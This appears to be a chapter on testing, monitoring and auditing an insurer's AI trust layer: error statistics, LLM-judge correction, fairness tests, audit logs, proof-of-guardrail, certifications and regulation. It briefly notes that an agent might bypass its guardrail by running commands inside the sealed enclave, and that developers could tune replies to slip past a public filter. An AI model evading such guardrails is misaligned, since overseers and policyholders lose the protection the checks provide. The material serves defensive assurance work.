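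Chance also affects release limits. Suppose the insurer requires 95 passes out of 100 independent tests. A version with a true pass rate of 97% would miss the limit in about 8% of attempts, and a version with a true pass rate of 93% would meet it in about 29%. With 1,000 tests and the same 95% limit, both risks fall below 1%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge choosing their own limits by intuition.

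Zhou recommends deciding in advance which test results block a release, which call for more review and which start an incident response, and having different people build and review the tests. Otherwise, a team about to launch will probably accept a result that falls just short of the limit.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the team draws 300 messages at random from the insurer's traffic, checks how the layer handled each one and finds no failures. If the layer really failed on 1% of messages, the chance of 300 clean results would be:

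0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

That is unlikely but possible, so by the usual 95% standard the team cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would be 1,000 messages a month at the insurer's volume. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still plausible after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*.

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Messages a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
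| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The insurer could tolerate 1,000 clumsy refusals a month but not 1,000 disclosed medical reports. Showing that such a serious failure is rare enough would take an impractical number of tests. It is better to design the system so that the failure is impossible, for example by taking the policy number from Anna's login.

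The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Running 100 prompts three times each does not count as 300 independent tests, because a prompt that passes once will probably pass again. The plausible failure rate is then closer to 3%. Tests that use 300 rewordings of ten questions are not independent either.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real traffic, which hostile tests do not. If one test attack in 300 succeeds, the insurer shouldn't conclude that only 0.3% of real attacks will, because a thief who finds the one that works will keep using it.

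### Correcting the errors of a model judge

Checking 3,000 answers by hand takes 100 hours at two minutes each, so many teams use a language model to judge them instead. The model also makes mistakes, and its raw count can be badly wrong.

Suppose a judge flags 6% of the insurer's answers as unsupported. From a sample that staff have labelled, the team knows that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% (another name for recall) and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it passes 97% of sound answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in two steps. The flagged answers are a mixture of real faults and false alarms, so if θ is the true share of bad answers:

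flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

Of 10,000 answers, about 345 would be bad. The judge would flag 310 of these, along with 290 sound answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the flagged share for the judge's error rates, using a method Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and adds a confidence interval.

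The interval matters because the team only has an estimate of the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a judge that looked for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and had error rates much like those in the example. It was right on 61 of 70 pairs that people had labelled similar and 91 of 94 that they had labelled different. With only 94 pairs labelled different, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If the insurer's figure rested on a sample that small, the true share of bad answers could be anywhere from zero to about 5.5%. With 1,000 sound answers in the sample, the range would narrow to roughly 2.0–4.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. When bad answers are rare, the insurer should therefore have staff label plenty of good ones.

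Correction cannot make up for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is when the judge does little better than guess. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring an agent that handled real transactions caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so a dashboard would have shown a defect rate of 0%, when the true rate could have been almost anything. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

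The error rates may also change when the insurer changes the model that writes the answers, because a better model can make subtler mistakes. The team should then label a new sample. It should also keep the judge's instructions and examples in a fixed order. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, reports that a judge's verdict can change when the same material appears in a different order.

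### Changing only the name

Zhou recommends checking for unequal treatment with paired tests, in which two prompts differ in only one personal characteristic. The insurer could take 200 past claims, remove the real names and submit each claim twice, once under the name Anna Weber and once under the name Ayşe Yılmaz.

Suppose the assistant sends both versions of a claim down the same track in 170 of 200 pairs. In the other 30 pairs, only Weber gets the fast track 21 times, and only Yılmaz gets it 9 times. If the name made no difference, each of these 30 pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that the name matters, and Weber's fast-track rate is (21 − 9)/200, or 6 percentage points, higher. The team should repeat the test with more names, because a single name can also suggest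 an age or a social class.

Some of the 30 pairs would probably have differed even with the same name on both versions, since the model's output varies. That randomness should favour each name equally often, so the team should look at which name the differences favour, not how many pairs differ.

Because the claim is identical, pairing rules out the innocent explanations that complicated the comparison of fast-track rates by age. But it also keeps the postcode and writing style the same, so an assistant could pass the name test and still treat a group worse based on either one. The insurer therefore needs the quarterly comparison as well.

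The team should run the paired test on the whole layer with its production settings. With masking on, the model should receive PERSON_0 both times and treat the claims alike, unless the detector recognises "Weber" but misses "Yılmaz". If masking is off, as it is for Salesforce's agents, the model receives both names.

Written replies need a different comparison. Zhou suggests measuring their length, structure and wording, and having experts read a sample for subtler differences. Zhou also describes the risk that an assistant gives fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites. The insurer could count how often each version of a reply explains how to appeal.

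### Whether a test measures the principle it is named after

Passing the name test doesn't establish that a system is fair, so a team that reports "fairness: passed" would be overstating its result. Social scientists have dealt with similar problems for decades when measuring ideas like democracy or ideology, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should borrow their methods.

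Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four parts: a broad idea with competing meanings, an explicit definition written from it that refers to things people can observe, instruments built to apply that definition, such as a classifier or instructions for human raters, and the measurements those instruments produce. AI researchers often skip the definition, which makes it hard to know what the numbers mean. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

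The main worked example is text that demeans social groups. A team picks the groups and lists patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. It then looks for weaknesses. Members of the groups might point out that the list omits slurs or calling disabled people "inspirational". The team can also compare its counts with a measure of hostility. If the two always rise and fall together, the "demeaning text" detector is probably detecting anger. The measures should differ when a policyholder calls an adjuster a useless liar, which is hostile but demeans no social group, or when someone calmly remarks that foreigners always exaggerate their claims, which is demeaning but doesn't sound angry.

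Other checks cover whether the scores predict something outside the test, such as complaints, and what happens when people act on the scores. For example, a filter that suppresses demeaning text might also block someone who wants help writing about abuse they have suffered.

The insurer's own tests have similar gaps.

| Label on the dashboard | What the test measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
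| Privacy | Share of account numbers masked | Health details in free text; what the provider keeps |
| Fairness | Effect of a name on claim sorting | Postcode, writing style and the fairness of the sorting rules |
| Accuracy | Share of replies that the file supports | Outdated files and wrong documents |
| Safety | Share of known attacks blocked | New attacks |
| Human oversight | Share of risky actions that a person approved | Whether that person would notice a bad one |

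The simplest remedy is to put the middle column on the dashboard.

Published filter benchmarks are no safer to take at face value, because reviews of AI benchmarks have found weaknesses that may also apply to them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found problems with definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined the claims based on them. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and also found that safety benchmarks can fail to fully capture the concepts they are supposed to measure.

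### One entry in the audit trail

Tests cover cases that the team chose, while the audit trail covers what happened to real policyholders. Zhou's standard is that a record should hold enough detail about prompts, model versions and outputs to investigate an incident without exposing protected data. An invented entry for Anna's question about her kitchen floor might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
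|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 14 March, 09:32:07; request 771204 | Which event this was |
| Identities | Policyholder 58213; claims assistant | Whose permissions applied |
| Versions | Model version; prompt template 41; guardrail settings 17 | Whether a recent change caused the problem |
| Records retrieved | Policy 20817, version of 1 January; claim 9905 | Whether the assistant used the right file |
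| Control decisions | Permission: allowed. Masking: three items replaced. Injection check: 0.12, limit 0.5, passed. Support check: 0.83, minimum 0.7, passed | Which controls ran and how close the result was |
| Tool calls and approvals | None | What the agent changed and who agreed |
| Outcome | Reply sent | What Anna received |
| Text | Link to the masked prompt and reply, in a separate store | The exact words |
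| Hash | A short code computed from this entry and the one before | Whether anyone has altered the record |

The versions are easy to forget and very hard to reconstruct six months later. The entry also needs a link to the reply Anna received, because running the prompt again may produce a different one.

The last field makes tampering visible because editing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the insurer should regularly store a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that protect the history of datasets and models in a similar way.

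Different people need different parts of the record. Engineers can do most of their work with versions, scores and outcomes. A complaints handler needs the text of one conversation, but should have to enter a reason before opening it, and the system logs that reason too. Administrators who can change a guardrail should not be able to delete its logs.

The insurer also has to decide how long to keep each part. A thief who broke in could read about 7.2 million messages if the insurer kept the text for six years, but about 300,000 if it kept the text for 90 days.

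A short retention period also makes later complaints harder to check. If Anna complains after eight months that the assistant promised her $10,000, and the text has been deleted, the rest of the entry can show which policy version the assistant used but not what it wrote. A reasonable compromise is to delete most text after a few months, keep the other fields for longer, and preserve the full record for open complaints, payout changes and anything a control blocked. The remaining fields are still personal data in practice, since a policy number can identify Anna.

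Replacing an account number with its hash is weak protection, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Recording a count of masked items instead is safer and usually enough. Zhou recommends testing the logs like any other part of the system, and the team can do this by searching them for the invented names it planted.

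### Rerunning the tests after a change

Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important tests and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The insurer should also run these tests whenever its guardrail settings change, because a single edit to them can weaken a control.

According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A single question may pass through separate model calls that check safety, sort by intent, rewrite the search, write the answer and format it. Each call needs a new test when its model changes, so the insurer should treat a model change as a full release.

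*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much an update has changed the system's behaviour:

D = share of test requests whose outcome differs between the old and new versions

An outcome here is a category such as "answer", "abstain" or "pass to a person". Suppose that 32 of the insurer's 500 test requests change category after an update, so D is 6.4%. The update corrects 17 of these and breaks the other 15, so the overall score rises by two. A team that looked only at the score would approve the update without seeing the 15 new failures. With D, the team can find the changed requests and read them, but it will miss changes within a category. If the answer changes from $5,000 to $50,000, both versions count as "answer", so the team still has to check the content.

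Because outputs vary, the team should first compare two runs of the old version. If those runs already differ on 5% of requests, a D of 6.4% is much less alarming.

### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. The provider may fix a bug, add a safety rule, move to different hardware or switch to a compressed version that costs less to run. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In their own test, a database function from the same model passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. They suspected an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation.

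Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues provide better evidence in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 services, although providers typically present these services as fixed versions.

The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Many services can return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages several requests and tests whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the model's text.

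Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes finding prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, then monitoring those answers. It reports that this costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

Neither method can show whether a change is harmful, so the insurer should rerun the full set of tests after an alert. If only the vendor can reach the model directly, the vendor should rerun them.

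### Monitoring without too many alerts

The insurer's own traffic changes as well. After a storm, policyholders send more messages about damage and distress, and a content filter may flag more of them even when it is working correctly. Zhou suggests tracking refusal rates, the mix of questions and user feedback, and rerunning some tests on the live system.

Suppose the filter normally flags about 80 messages a day. Chance alone would move that figure between roughly 60 and 100, so a day with only 25 flags is worth investigating. A drop is easy to overlook because users rarely complain when a filter stops blocking messages.

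For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on such systems in banking, e-commerce and other industries. One team had taken a few months to notice that a faulty filter was discarding a quarter of its data. A participant said the tricky thing about the measurements is that "they naturally go up or down", so a change does not always mean something is wrong.

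If the insurer watches 40 measurements and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will get about 146 false alarms a year. With two real faults a year, almost 99% of its alerts would be false. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated false alerts cause alert fatigue, and that some teams end up ignoring or disabling their monitors. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from a survey of 91 practitioners, though only about a third of them answered the question on difficulties.

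One team in the focus groups acts only when several measurements change together, such as when input data goes missing and the model's predictions shift. The insurer could page someone at night if the number of prompts the filter flags falls sharply and test prompts also start getting through, and leave changes in a single measurement for a weekly review. This would miss a fault that shows in only one measurement, so the most serious signals, such as an invented account number reaching the provider, should raise an alert by themselves.

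Fixing a problem takes time even after someone notices it. About 40% of the practitioners in Naveed and colleagues' survey said finding and resolving a problem took three days to more than a week. At the insurer, a fault that lasted a week would affect more than 20,000 messages.

### How much of this companies do

Researchers have proposed many of these controls, but there is little evidence on whether monitors and audit trails still work after two years of staff changes and model updates. Nirujan and colleagues looked for studies that put responsible-AI principles into practice in working machine-learning systems, and 44 met their criteria. Most of the research concerns deployment, monitoring, audit and compliance, but few studies evaluated a mechanism over a long period in production.

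The 44 studies also give human oversight relatively little attention. Many mention the need for a person to review decisions, but fewer explain how to assign that responsibility or test whether the review works. None address sustainability, one of Salesforce's five principles.

The review covers machine learning in general, and research on generative AI may look somewhat different. The two reviewers who judged the full texts also had low agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.28) and settled their conflicts by discussion, so another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of studies.

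In one of the 44 studies, *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined what developers record in 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for responsible AI in their code or discussions. They classified a sample of 340 from 2,937 logging statements.

| What the statement logs | Number | Share |
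|---|---|---|
| General messages, such as debugging notes | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the 340 statements recorded a fairness or privacy measure. By the rule of thumb used for the 300 clean tests, up to about 0.9% of all the statements could still do so, or around 26 across 85 projects. Much of this code trains models and does not serve customers, so a commercial trust layer may well log more. But the developers of these projects were more likely than most to care about these issues, and several projects already used software that calculates fairness measures, where a developer could have added a line to save the result in a few minutes.

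## Checking a vendor's claims from outside

The insurer can test its own assistant as often as it likes, but it cannot inspect the vendor's servers or the model provider's. An outside auditor or a regulator often starts with even less access. All of them have to decide how far to believe claims about controls that run on someone else's machines.

### Five common claims

Salesforce lists five protections on its page for developers, and other vendors make similar claims. An outsider can check some of these claims far more easily than others.

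| Claim | Who controls it | Evidence that could confirm it | What an outsider can see | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer masks sensitive data | The vendor builds the detector; the customer chooses some settings | The prompt exactly as it left for the model | Planted names, if the audit trail shows outgoing prompts | A new feature that skips masking |
| The model provider retains nothing | The model provider | The contract, plus an inspection of the provider's storage | Almost nothing | A new exception, or a switch to another provider |
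| Filters screen harmful output | The vendor supplies the filter; the customer often decides what it blocks | The filter's verdicts on labelled examples | Whether harmful test replies get through | The filter's model, threshold or default action |
| Answers rest on company data | The customer supplies the documents; the vendor runs the search | The retrieved passages beside each reply | Whether replies match documents the customer knows | The search ranking, the index or the model |
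| The system logs everything | The vendor writes the log; the customer may set how long to keep it | Test requests matched against log entries | Entries for its own requests | A new feature that writes no entries |

Published accounts conflict on whether Salesforce masks data for agents, so the insurer should rely on its test with a fictional policyholder. But that test can't show whether data was masked if the audit trail stores the unmasked prompt. If the vendor lets customers connect their own model, the insurer can instead connect the assistant to its own server and read the prompts it receives.

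No comparable test exists for retention. The insurer could put a nonsense phrase in a prompt and watch for it in the output of the provider's later models. If the phrase appeared, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but the insurer would learn almost nothing from its absence, because a provider can store text for years without training a model on it.

Grounding is the easiest claim to check, because the insurer owns the documents. It can load a test policy with an unusual limit, such as $7,431, and ask the assistant about it. An assistant that answers $5,000 took the figure from somewhere else. The insurer should then delete the test policy and ask again, since a well-grounded assistant would reply that it cannot find the limit.

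To check the logs, the insurer can send 200 requests at recorded times, including some that a filter should block and some that should time out, and then look for all 200 entries. Even if it finds them all, up to about 1.5% of all entries could still be missing, by the statistical rule of three (3/200).

### Ranking the evidence

The table below ranks the types of evidence roughly by how hard they would be for a vendor to produce if the control didn't exist.

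| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | What the vendor is willing to claim in public | It may describe the general design and omit exceptions |
| Contract | What the vendor owes the customer | A promise can exist without any mechanism behind it |
| Certificate | That an auditor examined a defined scope | The scope may leave out the feature the customer uses |
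| Inspection of settings | That a control was on for one feature at one moment | "On" may mean that the control only writes to a log |
| Tests from outside | How the product handled the tester's examples | Other inputs, or the next update, may give other results |
| Log samples | What happened to real requests | The vendor may pick the sample |
| Inspection of systems | The actual code, storage and configuration | The findings may be out of date within weeks |
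| Cryptographic proof | That particular code ran for a particular reply | The code may work badly |

The best evidence depends on the claim. For data retention, a contract is more useful than outside tests, because outside tests cannot examine the provider's storage and a contract at least gives the insurer grounds to sue. Log samples are much more useful if the insurer picks the requests itself, by date and time, and asks the vendor for those entries.

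A listing in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI can look like stronger evidence than it is. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many governments have adopted, and its catalogue includes an entry titled *Einstein Trust Layer*. A salesperson could truthfully tell the insurer that the OECD lists the product.

It is unclear who wrote the entry. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* accepts entries from both toolmakers and third parties, and the entry's disclaimer refers only to "the originating authors". The text could easily be Salesforce's. It says zero data retention "ensures" that providers do not store prompts, although the protection is a contractual promise.

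The OECD probably checks the descriptions of the tools it lists without testing the tools themselves. Its staff vet submissions for "accuracy and objectivity", and it removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, but it states in its disclaimer that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools. The catalogue also invites users to report their experience with each tool, but the Trust Layer's entry has no reports. The insurer should treat the listing as a vendor statement.

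### Proof that a guardrail ran

A vendor could advertise a guardrail and then leave it off to save time or money. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to catch this without making the vendor reveal its product. Their method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a server in which hardware protects the running program from outside changes. It works like this:

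1. The developer publishes a program that contains the guardrail and loads it into the sealed area. The hardware computes a hash of the program, *m*.
2. The developer then loads its private agent. The public program controls everything that goes into and out of the agent.
3. When a user sends a question *x* and the system produces a reply *r*, the program computes a second hash, *d*, from both. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d*.
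4. The user computes the expected *m* from the published program, recomputes *d* from the conversation, and checks the signature against the cloud company's public key.

The second hash is:

d = Hash(x, r)

If the vendor edits the guardrail, *m* no longer matches, and the same happens to *d* if the vendor shows Anna Weber a different reply from the one the guardrail checked. The design also allows a hash of the reply alone, but this is weaker for an insurer because a signed "Yes, that is covered" could come from a conversation about a different kind of damage.

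Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud and tested it by tampering with it. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time. Running inside the sealed area made the guardrails and replies 25–38% slower, and signing added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. An ordinary server that could run the same agent cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month, so the extra cost would be small for an insurer.

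Such a proof does not show that the guardrail works. In the same experiments, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe items. If the insurer's traffic contained 1,000 violations a month and the filter caught the same share, it would miss 460, and every miss could carry a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as "proof-of-safety".

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise on a private copy until a misleading reply gets through. The agent itself might bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the sealed area, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which cannot execute anything.

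The user still has to trust several companies as well. Amazon has to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the service but not what the service did with the call. An insurer that wanted a complete proof would have to run the filter's model inside the sealed area too, which would cost more.

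The method would still be valuable for a vendor's most important filters. If someone switches a filter off for two days, an outside test can miss the gap, but a proof attached to every reply would reveal it at once. However, the method requires an open guardrail, and many vendors keep their detectors secret.

### What the certificates cover

Companies that buy AI products most often see three certificates or audit reports: ISO/IEC 42001 (the AI management standard), SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an American type of audit report on a service company's controls. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

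| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The organisation's AI inventory, risk assessments, controls and reviews | General controls for security and, where the vendor includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | A particular agent, against more than 50 controls |
| Who does the work | An accredited certification body | An independent accounting firm, under the profession's rules | An auditor that AIUC has accredited; AIUC runs the technical tests |
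| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Duration | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The report covers a past date or period | Yearly audit, with quarterly retests |
| Coverage of product behaviour | Little | Little | Fairly broad, for the agent in scope |

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 first review the management system's documents and design, then evaluate how it operates. The audit can show that the vendor has a process for finding and fixing a weak filter, but not how many harmful replies the filter misses.

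Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Trust OS* that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, so much depends on whether the auditor understands the technology. A "Type 1" report covers the design of controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they operated over a period, so the insurer should ask for Type 2. Besides the auditor's opinion, the insurer should read the exceptions, the list of things the vendor expects its customers to do, and the list of subcontractors that the audit left out. If the model provider is one of those subcontractors, the report provides no evidence about the provider's data retention.

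AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what an agent does. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the vendor fix them, and then attacks the agent to test for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. Sensiba, which also offers these audits, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

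The case for certification rests mainly on access and effort. A vendor won't let every customer read its production code, but it may let one auditor do so. Bandara and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence by hand for a typical security audit takes more than 100 hours. A vendor with 300 customers would need more than 30,000 hours to repeat that work for each one. Certification also makes vendors fix problems. If AIUC finds that an agent can send data to any web address, and the vendor closes the hole before the audit, customers are safer whether or not they trust the certificate.

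One objection to AIUC-1 is that it leaves too much to the vendor. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which ones to certify. The insurer's vendor could certify an agent that answers questions, then sell the insurer an uncertified one that changes payout accounts. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason to be less thorough. Under ISO/IEC 42001, outside bodies at least accredit the auditors. Schellman has that accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but its authority to audit against AIUC-1 comes from AIUC.

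AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. That argument is reasonable for harms that lead to insurance claims, such as a stolen payout, but much weaker for harms that may never lead to one, such as slower service for older policyholders.

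A dispute over Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, shows how much a buyer depends on the auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported in March that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without real checks. Delve denied this, saying that it supplied only standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. The IANS report did not establish whether the allegations were true, but if they are, hundreds of companies may hold audit reports that do not reflect their actual controls.

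On balance, the insurer should ask for certificates and give them moderate weight. A recent AIUC-1 report on the exact agent it plans to use would be good evidence that someone had attacked that agent and recorded the results. The report would not cover the insurer's own documents, permissions and thresholds, which cause many of the failures that matter most to Anna.

### Who answers for a failure

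Salesforce holds its customers "ultimately responsible" for the responses they share, reasoning that people associate a reply with the brand that sends it, whether a person or a model wrote it. This position obviously serves a vendor's interests, but courts and tribunals may well agree with it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger who had booked flights after a grandmother's death took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest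 and fees.

The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer there, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. So an insurer should not expect a citation or a line such as "please check your policy" to protect it when the reply is wrong. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, which might reason differently, but an insurer would be unwise to plan on that.

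Someone other than the insurer may have caused the failure. In the ForcedLeak case, the expired domain was on a list that Salesforce maintained, while the records at risk belonged to its customers. The insurer's contract then determines whether it can recover its losses, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the insurer pays $200,000 a year and a leak costs it $1.5 million, such a cap would leave it with $1.3 million of the loss even if the vendor admitted fault. The insurer can negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, buy its own insurance, or keep the most sensitive records away from the product.

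The contract should also set out how quickly the vendor must report an incident and who pays to notify policyholders. It should cover whether the vendor must hand over logs for an investigation, because a liability clause is hard to use if only the vendor has the evidence.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers. Most of its requirements apply to the high-risk tier, which includes many systems for hiring and credit assessment. Bandara and colleagues list the main requirements as an assessment of conformity with the Act, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring once the product is on the market. These fall mainly on the company that supplies the system.

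Customers that deploy a high-risk system have duties too. Article 26 of the Act as adopted requires them to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system can also take on the supplier's duties. This could matter a great deal to insurers, which like to give assistants their own brand.

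The insurance uses that the Act lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an assistant that handles home and motor claims would probably fall outside the list. Article 50 separately requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

The Act's dates need more care than its duties because the EU has amended it through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, publishes a guide to the package. A timetable from before the amendments may be wrong, so the insurer's lawyers should take the dates for high-risk systems from the current text. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is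 higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Those powers apply to model providers such as OpenAI and do not extend to checking the insurer's masking settings.

### When a regulator tests the claim

Regulators can also act against false advertising without an AI-specific law. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Workado, the seller of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Guessing would be about 50% accurate if half the texts came from AI.

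The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado sold the tool for all kinds of writing, including blog posts. The claimed 98% accuracy may have been roughly right for essays. Trust-layer vendors can make the same mistake by quoting a masking rate measured on clean English text to an insurer whose policyholders write hurried messages in Hindi.

Under the final order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the following three years. The order does not require Workado to make its detectors more accurate, so buyers still have to judge whether they are good enough.

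### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside checks on automated tools that play a major part in hiring or promotion. Employers who use one must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool outweighs or overrules other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The public cannot tell which, a situation the paper calls "null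 compliance".

Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. But a published audit that shows discrimination could lead to a lawsuit costing far more, so an employer might reasonably decide that it is cheaper not to publish. A vendor that knows its filter's recall is poor has a similar reason not to publish that figure.

The published audits also had serious gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports that covered 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results.

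The audits compare groups with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 does not require employers to reach it. Most of the audits reported ratios above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often change the results. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men (50%) and 210 of 500 women (42%), a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would be 270 out of 700, or about 39%, and the ratio would fall to 0.77. The insurer should therefore check how many people were left out of any fairness figure, including its own.

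According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave it largely to auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Many employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's model or training data. The insurer is in the same position with its assistant.

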